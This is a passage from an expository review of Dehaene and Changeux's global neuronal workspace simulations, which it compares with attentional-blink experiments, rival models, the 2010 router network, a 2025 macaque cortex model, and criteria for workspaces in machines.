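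During the blink, the neurons that code for T2 in C and D fire less. Power in the gamma band (oscillations of roughly 20 to 100 cycles a second) also drops, as does the correlation between distant T2 neurons. *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, a review of brain rhythms in the attentional blink, describes an earlier theory by Fell and colleagues in which the loss of gamma activity causes the blink. They suggested that late processing of T1 suppresses an early gamma response that the brain needs to select and identify T2. In the workspace model, the oscillations have no computational role. They weaken because T2 has failed to set off the reverberation that would have strengthened them.

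The chance of missing T2 at each lag roughly follows the activity that T1 is still causing in C and D. The length of the blink therefore depends on how long ignition lasts, which in turn depends on the adaptation settings, so the model deserves little credit for producing a blink of a few hundred milliseconds. It is more informative that the model produces a blink at all and that the blink spares the early levels.

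### Blocking by spontaneous activity

Ignition can also happen without a stimulus. In the 2005 simulation, this is rare when the neuromodulatory current is between −0.6 and −1.0. It becomes common beyond −1.0, and past −1.2 the network ignites repeatedly. In versions where more than two representations compete, they take over in random order. Dehaene and Changeux liken the sequence to William James's stream of consciousness, though it consists of separate episodes with sharp transitions between them.

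Spontaneous ignition almost always starts in D and spreads down through C and B to A, the reverse of the order that a stimulus produces. Firing rates approach 50 to 100 spikes a second and tend to be lower at the bottom. Once under way, spontaneous ignition closely resembles ignition caused by a stimulus.

To test whether this activity could block perception, Dehaene and Changeux set the current to −1.0 and found a period in which the columns for stimulus 1 ignited spontaneously. They then reran the program from exactly the same starting state, adding stimulus 2 at a different time in each run, so any difference between the runs had to come from the added stimulus.

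When stimulus 2 arrived before or after the spontaneous episode, it caused full ignition. When it arrived during the episode, it produced only a first peak, which passed through A2 and B2 and occasionally reached C2 and D2. The competition worked both ways, since a stimulus that arrived just before the spontaneous episode was due prevented it.

Raising vigilance therefore makes the network more responsive to weak stimuli, but raising it further fills the workspace with spontaneous activity that blocks stimuli from entering.

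The demonstration shows the mechanism clearly but covers only one selected episode, so it does not estimate how often such blocking would occur. Duration is also a problem for the comparison with inattentional blindness, because one spontaneous ignition lasts 200 to 300 ms, whereas some of Mack and Rock's participants missed a circle that stayed in view for 700 ms. To block a stimulus for that long, the network would probably need several ignitions in close succession, without the stimulus triggering its own ignition in the gaps between them. Dehaene and Changeux did not report a simulation of this.

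### What the spiking network leaves out

The simulated hierarchy stops at level D. Changeux and Dehaene assume that D would pass its signals to other workspace areas, and that in a larger simulation these signals would spread throughout the workspace. The spiking network models only the local conditions that might start this broadcasting, so no memory, language or motor system receives the ignited content.

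The network also has no way to report a stimulus. When Dehaene and Changeux describe T2 as unseen, they mean that its columns did not ignite. They infer the missing report from their theory, so the simulation can't independently test whether ignition makes a stimulus reportable. Because the network has no task and does not learn, nothing in it marks T1 as relevant, and T1 wins at short lags because it arrives first. They acknowledge that selecting relevant stimuli would require a reward-based evaluation system.

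In a real brain, higher visual areas respond to increasingly abstract properties, such as the identity of an object. In the network, every level has the same two columns, so C and D add no new information about the stimulus, only competition and feedback. The network also leaves out the items that laboratory versions of the blink usually present after T2, which make T2 harder to see. A later network, in *The Brain's Router*, imitates these items with a mask, a 100-ms burst of competing activity at the first sensory stage immediately after T2.

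## Judging the simulations against experiments and later models

In the spiking network, T2 either causes ignition or fails to. If ignition is what makes a stimulus visible, people in an attentional blink should see T2 clearly on some trials and not at all on others, rather than seeing it become gradually fainter as it moves into the blink.

### Ratings of the second target

Sergent and Dehaene's visibility scale appeared less than 300 ms after T2, and participants' ratings fell into two groups. Participants rated T2 either as invisible as when no T2 was shown, or as visible as when they had no task on T1. The blink changed how many trials fell into each group.

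The simulation reproduced this pattern but had not predicted it. Sergent's 2005 thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, introduces the network as a mechanism that could account for what she and Dehaene had already observed.

Participants might have pushed the cursor to the ends of the scale out of habit. To check, Sergent and Dehaene showed ten people a single masked number word for between 14 and 86 ms, with no T1. The ratings formed one cluster, which moved steadily up the scale as the word lasted longer. A third experiment combined the two designs. When a 57 ms word followed T1 by 258 ms, one cluster of ratings lay at zero and another at around 65 per cent visibility. At a lag of 688 ms, the cluster at zero shrank. Participants therefore used the middle of the scale when they had reason to, and the blink still produced a separate group of complete misses.

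The graded ratings are harder to explain with the network. As the word was shown for longer, participants reported seeing a few features, then single letters, and finally the whole word. Sergent and Dehaene suggest that longer exposure lets richer information into consciousness. But the network has only one code for each stimulus, so it can't represent part of a word. At best, it can be used to explain whether people see something, but not how much they see.

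Masking does not always give graded ratings. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a digit for 16 ms and varied the delay before a mask of surrounding letters. Ratings split into "seen" and "not seen", with few in between, and the proportion of seen trials rose steeply at delays around 44 ms. The results may differ because people can see part of a word more easily than part of a digit. The experiments also varied the masking differently, so they don't settle the matter.

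### When seen and unseen trials diverge

Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the blink in 2005. The recordings Dehaene shows in his lecture match the order of events in the simulation. Early visual responses at 96 and 180 ms were the same whether or not people saw T2. The responses diverged suddenly at around 270 ms, and by 436 to 576 ms the difference had become all-or-none in the P3, a broad positive wave also called the P300.

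The simulations match human data less closely in other respects. In the 2005 simulation, seen and unseen trials diverged at about 110 ms, less than half the time it takes in people. Dehaene notes that the N400, a response to a word's meaning, can partly persist when the word is not seen. In the network, a blocked stimulus produces only a short pulse at the sensory levels, far less processing than people seem to give to words they miss.

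In these experiments participants had to report what they saw, and choosing a report could itself split the trials into two groups. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, therefore compared listening with and without a report. Twenty people heard vowels in noise at several levels around the threshold of hearing. They identified each vowel and rated its audibility in one session, and did unrelated tasks while hearing the same sounds in the other.

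The analysis relied on how much brain activity varied between trials with the same sound. If late activity is always either 0 or 1, and is 1 on a fraction p of trials, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which equals 0.3 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. Variability should therefore peak at the threshold, where late activity reaches 1 on half the trials. If activity instead rose smoothly with the strength of the sound, there would be no reason to expect such a peak.

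In both sessions, Sergent and colleagues found the peak from about 250 to 300 ms after the sound. In the session without a report, they occasionally asked participants what was on their minds. Activity between 250 and 700 ms predicted whether they would answer that it was the sound. This is the best human evidence for the two-humped distribution in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation. It doesn't show that long-distance loops cause the split, because a strong enough local loop could also have two stable states.

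The P3 disappeared when participants had nothing to report. A different late response replaced it, and activity persisted in temporal and inferior frontal areas but not in areas that prepare movements. The all-or-none P3 in the blink recordings may therefore be due in large part to the task. This matters more for the wider theory, whose supporters had used the P3 as a sign of conscious access, than for the simulations, which contain neither a report nor a P3.

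A larger test also bears mainly on the wider workspace theory. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025), supporters of the two rival theories committed to predictions before the consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people, who viewed clearly visible images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Frontal cortex carried information about an image's category, as workspace theorists expected, but little about some other features that people could plainly see. It also generally lacked the second burst of activity that the theorists had predicted for the moment the image vanished.

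The spiking simulations did not predict that second burst. Given a long stimulus, the network keeps firing until the stimulus ends. The consortium found activity that tracked an image's duration mainly at the back of the cortex, which fits the network poorly if its top levels represent frontal areas.

### Experience without access

Even the experiment without a task used people's answers to interpret their brain activity. If Block is right that people can experience more than they can report, these answers miss some of their experience. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has proposed that signals passing back and forth between visual areas are enough to produce such experience, without frontal cortex.

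Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues class Block's unreported letters as preconscious. They distinguish preconscious stimuli from subliminal ones, which are too weak to ignite the workspace even when it is free. In the spiking network, a 5 ms stimulus at low vigilance is subliminal. T2 is preconscious during the attentional blink because it fails to ignite the workspace only while T1 occupies the higher columns.

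Lamme could accept all of this and still disagree about what a person experiences during the blink. The network has feedback connections from B2 to A2, so on his view someone whose brain behaved like the simulation might experience T2 without being able to report it. Sergent sets the dispute aside in her thesis, arguing that access covers most of conscious experience and is a good place to start. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't answer Block's objection.

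### Explaining the blink without a workspace

Marvin Chun and Mary Potter's 1995 psychological model already explains the main pattern. In their model, every stimulus goes through a first stage of processing, but the second stage, which people need in order to report a stimulus, handles only one at a time. While T1 occupies the second stage, a later item can erase T2. Sergent and Dehaene present the workspace as a neural version of this model. The all-or-none ratings therefore support a bottleneck that T2 either passes or doesn't, but they don't show that the bottleneck is a global workspace.

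Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2005. In their model, T1 triggers a brief release of noradrenaline across the cortex from the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus. This release boosts processing, and the nucleus then can't respond strongly again for a few hundred milliseconds. People miss T2 if it arrives during this pause, but if it comes immediately after T1, it benefits from the same release. This explains why people often see T2 at the very shortest lags, which is hard to account for with a network whose higher columns suppress each other.

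*Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* offers another interpretation of the 2005 recordings, in which the areas that would set up the task on T2 are still discriminating and storing T1. Early visual responses to T2 still occur, but the brain reorganises itself for the second task only after finishing the first.

Experiments show that the blink weakens when T1 is easier to see, which helps to separate these explanations. *The Brain's Router* points out that pure competition between T1 and T2 would have the opposite effect, because a stronger T1 should suppress T2 more. The 2003 network relies on such competition. Its ignition also lasts a roughly fixed time, so an easier T1 would not release the higher columns any sooner. An explanation based on the time needed to finish a task fits this result better.

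### Performing tasks with spiking neurons

Changeux and Dehaene had not managed to build a useful task-performing model from spiking neurons. Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues partly filled this gap in 2010 with the model in *The Brain's Router*, which has about 20,000 spiking neurons and 46 million connections. It receives stimuli through two senses and responds separately to each.

The router is a group of neurons that link stimuli to responses. Other neurons represent the current task and prepare the relevant part of the router to accumulate sensory signals. When the accumulated activity reaches a threshold, motor neurons fire a burst, which counts as the response. That burst also triggers inhibition that clears the task so the next one can begin.

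The modellers mainly wanted to explain the psychological refractory period, the delay that people show when they have to respond quickly to two stimuli in close succession. In the model, the neurons for the two tasks inhibit each other. The second stimulus passes through the sensory levels normally, then waits in the higher ones until the first task is over. This wait reproduces two effects seen in people at short lags. Presenting the second stimulus 50 ms earlier makes its response time about 50 ms longer, and extra sensory processing of that stimulus doesn't lengthen the response time, because the network can do it during the wait.

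The same network produces a blink when a mask follows T2. The mask makes T2's trace fade faster as it waits for the router, so the trace is sometimes gone by the time the router is free. The modellers counted T2 as seen when the network responded to it correctly.

| Condition | Lag | Mean response time to T1 | T2 seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard T1 | 500 ms | – | 90% |
| Standard T1 | 50 ms | 396 ms | 49% |
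| T1 10 per cent stronger | 50 ms | 318 ms | 76% |
| T1 masked | 50 ms | 869 ms | 26% |

A stronger T1 weakens the blink, as it does in people, because the first task finishes sooner. In this explanation, T2 reaches the higher sensory levels, which it did not do in the 2003 network, but fades while the first task is still running.

The router model improves on the earlier spiking networks because it makes responses, so the modellers don't have to infer a report from ignition. But they wired in every link between a stimulus and a response, along with the order of the two tasks. The router model has realistic units but can't learn tasks, whereas the 1998 network learns a task by searching for a rule through trial and error, using very simple units.

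The model's designers also proposed that the P3 wave reflects activity in its router system. This fits the later finding that the P3 disappears when people don't have to respond. If the proposal is right, the P3 is a sign of using information in a task, not of conscious access in general.

### A model built on the wiring of the macaque cortex

Dehaene and colleagues arranged the levels of their 2003 network in a neat chain. Real cortical areas have many more connections, of unequal strength, and it was not obvious that ignition would still occur with such connections. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues tested this with a model of 40 areas of the macaque cortex in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025). Sergent and Dehaene co-wrote the paper, so it extends their earlier models and is not an independent check on them.

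Each area contains two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population. The strengths of the connections between areas come from experiments in which anatomists injected tracers and counted the labelled cells. The model also adjusts excitation in each area according to the number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive most excitatory signals. It simulates the average activity of each population rather than individual spikes.

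To simulate the detection of a faint stimulus, Klatzmann and colleagues injected a small current into the primary visual cortex (V1) for 50 ms. Activity in V1 rose in proportion to the current and soon returned to baseline. On some trials, activity in frontal and parietal areas then climbed to about 40 spikes a second by around 200 ms and stayed there. On others, it fell back below 5. The same stimulus could lead to either result because the model contains random noise. The modellers had tuned it so that one prefrontal area, 9/46d, would have two stable states. About 17 areas behaved this way, which is more informative than the behaviour of 9/46d itself.

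#### How the bifurcation works

To see why a trial goes one way or the other, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to a single area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Its excitation, on a scale from 0 to 1, has three steady states before the stimulus:

- a stable low state near 0
- an unstable state near 0.2
- a stable high state near 0.5

The stimulus causes a bifurcation that removes the lower two states, so activity starts to climb towards the high one. When the stimulus ends after 50 ms, all three states return, and the unstable one acts as a threshold. If excitation has passed about 0.2, it continues up to the high state without further input; otherwise it falls back to the low state. Noise makes the climb faster on some trials than on others, so the same stimulus can cause ignition on one trial and not on another. A stronger stimulus speeds up the climb and makes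 ignition more likely.

This explanation is more precise than the one available in 2005, when Dehaene and Changeux showed that activity jumped at a threshold but found only weak evidence about what made activity cross it on a particular trial. Adaptation ends ignition in the 2005 network, whereas in the macaque model ignition lasts until the trial ends or the modellers remove the vigilance signal.

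#### Fast and slow receptors

The 2003 network assigned AMPA receptors to all bottom-up signals and NMDA receptors to all top-down ones. Klatzmann and colleagues instead searched for combinations that would sustain activity in the association areas alone. Some combinations produced no sustained activity, and others ignited the whole cortex, including the early visual areas. For the search to succeed, bottom-up signals had to act mainly on excitatory neurons through AMPA receptors. Top-down signals had to reach both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors.

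The 2003 assumption was therefore right about the direction of the difference but too extreme. In one top-down pathway of the macaque model, from a parietal area to the visual area V2, the peak AMPA current is more than five times the peak NMDA current, although this pathway has one of the largest NMDA contributions in the network. The two facts are compatible because the modellers measure a receptor's contribution by its strength multiplied by its duration. A current a fifth as high that lasts 20 times as long delivers four times as much charge. (These last figures are illustrative.)

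The models differ more seriously in the connections within an area. In the 2003 network, all excitation within a column uses AMPA receptors. In the macaque model, ignition at realistic firing rates requires NMDA receptors to carry a large share of the local excitation. Frontal and parietal areas fired at about 40 spikes a second when the local NMDA fraction was 0.8, and at 173 when it was 0.2. With NMDA alone, the high-activity state disappeared.

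In the macaque model, the NMDA share of receptors also falls from sensory to higher areas, because early areas receive so much NMDA-rich feedback. This looks odd at first, since researchers studying working memory had stressed the role of NMDA receptors in prefrontal cortex, which suggests that the share should rise. Klatzmann and colleagues compared the model with measured receptor densities in 109 regions of the macaque cortex. AMPA and NMDA receptors both became more common per neuron towards the top of the hierarchy, but the NMDA share fell, with a correlation of −0.81. The model still ignited when they adjusted it to match the measured shares.

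Klatzmann and colleagues call this a confirmed prediction. It is a good result, especially since the versions of the model that failed to ignite properly lacked the gradient. But the receptor data had already appeared in 2023, and earlier studies had found a similar gradient in humans. The measurements also give only one total for each area, so they can't show how NMDA receptors are divided among bottom-up, top-down and local connections. The model's mechanism depends on that division, which nobody has yet measured directly.

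#### The missing second peak

One of the most distinctive results of the early spiking networks was a second peak of firing at their sensory levels. V1 in the macaque model lacks this peak, and the feedback it receives tends to have a net inhibitory effect. In real brains, some studies have found late activity in early sensory areas, but many have found little or none. In the 2021 listening experiment, some early patterns of activity came back later with their polarity reversed, which net inhibitory feedback could explain. The second peak now looks like a doubtful guide to what happens in the cortex.

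The macaque model leaves out the layers of the cortex, the delays between areas and the thalamus, all of which the 2003 network included in some form. Klatzmann and colleagues gave it only one stimulus at a time and left the attentional blink to future work. They also counted a stimulus as detected when area 9/46d stayed active, so the link between ignition and report is an assumption, as it was in 2003. They acknowledge that their model would still explain ignition even if ignition is not conscious access.

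### Workspace criteria for machines

Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued in 2017 that a machine would behave as though it were conscious if it could both make information globally available and monitor itself. None of these networks monitors itself, so the remaining question is whether they have a global workspace.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues set out four criteria for a global workspace. A system should have specialised modules that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity that selects among their contents, and a broadcast that reaches all the modules. It should also be able to use the workspace to call on modules one after another in complex tasks.

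None of the networks meets all four criteria. The 1998 network has parallel processors and a workspace that acts on them, but it performs only a single step at a time. The 2003 and 2005 networks have competition for limited capacity but no broadcast to other modules. The router model comes closest to meeting the last criterion because it completes two tasks in sequence, but its designers fixed that sequence in advance.
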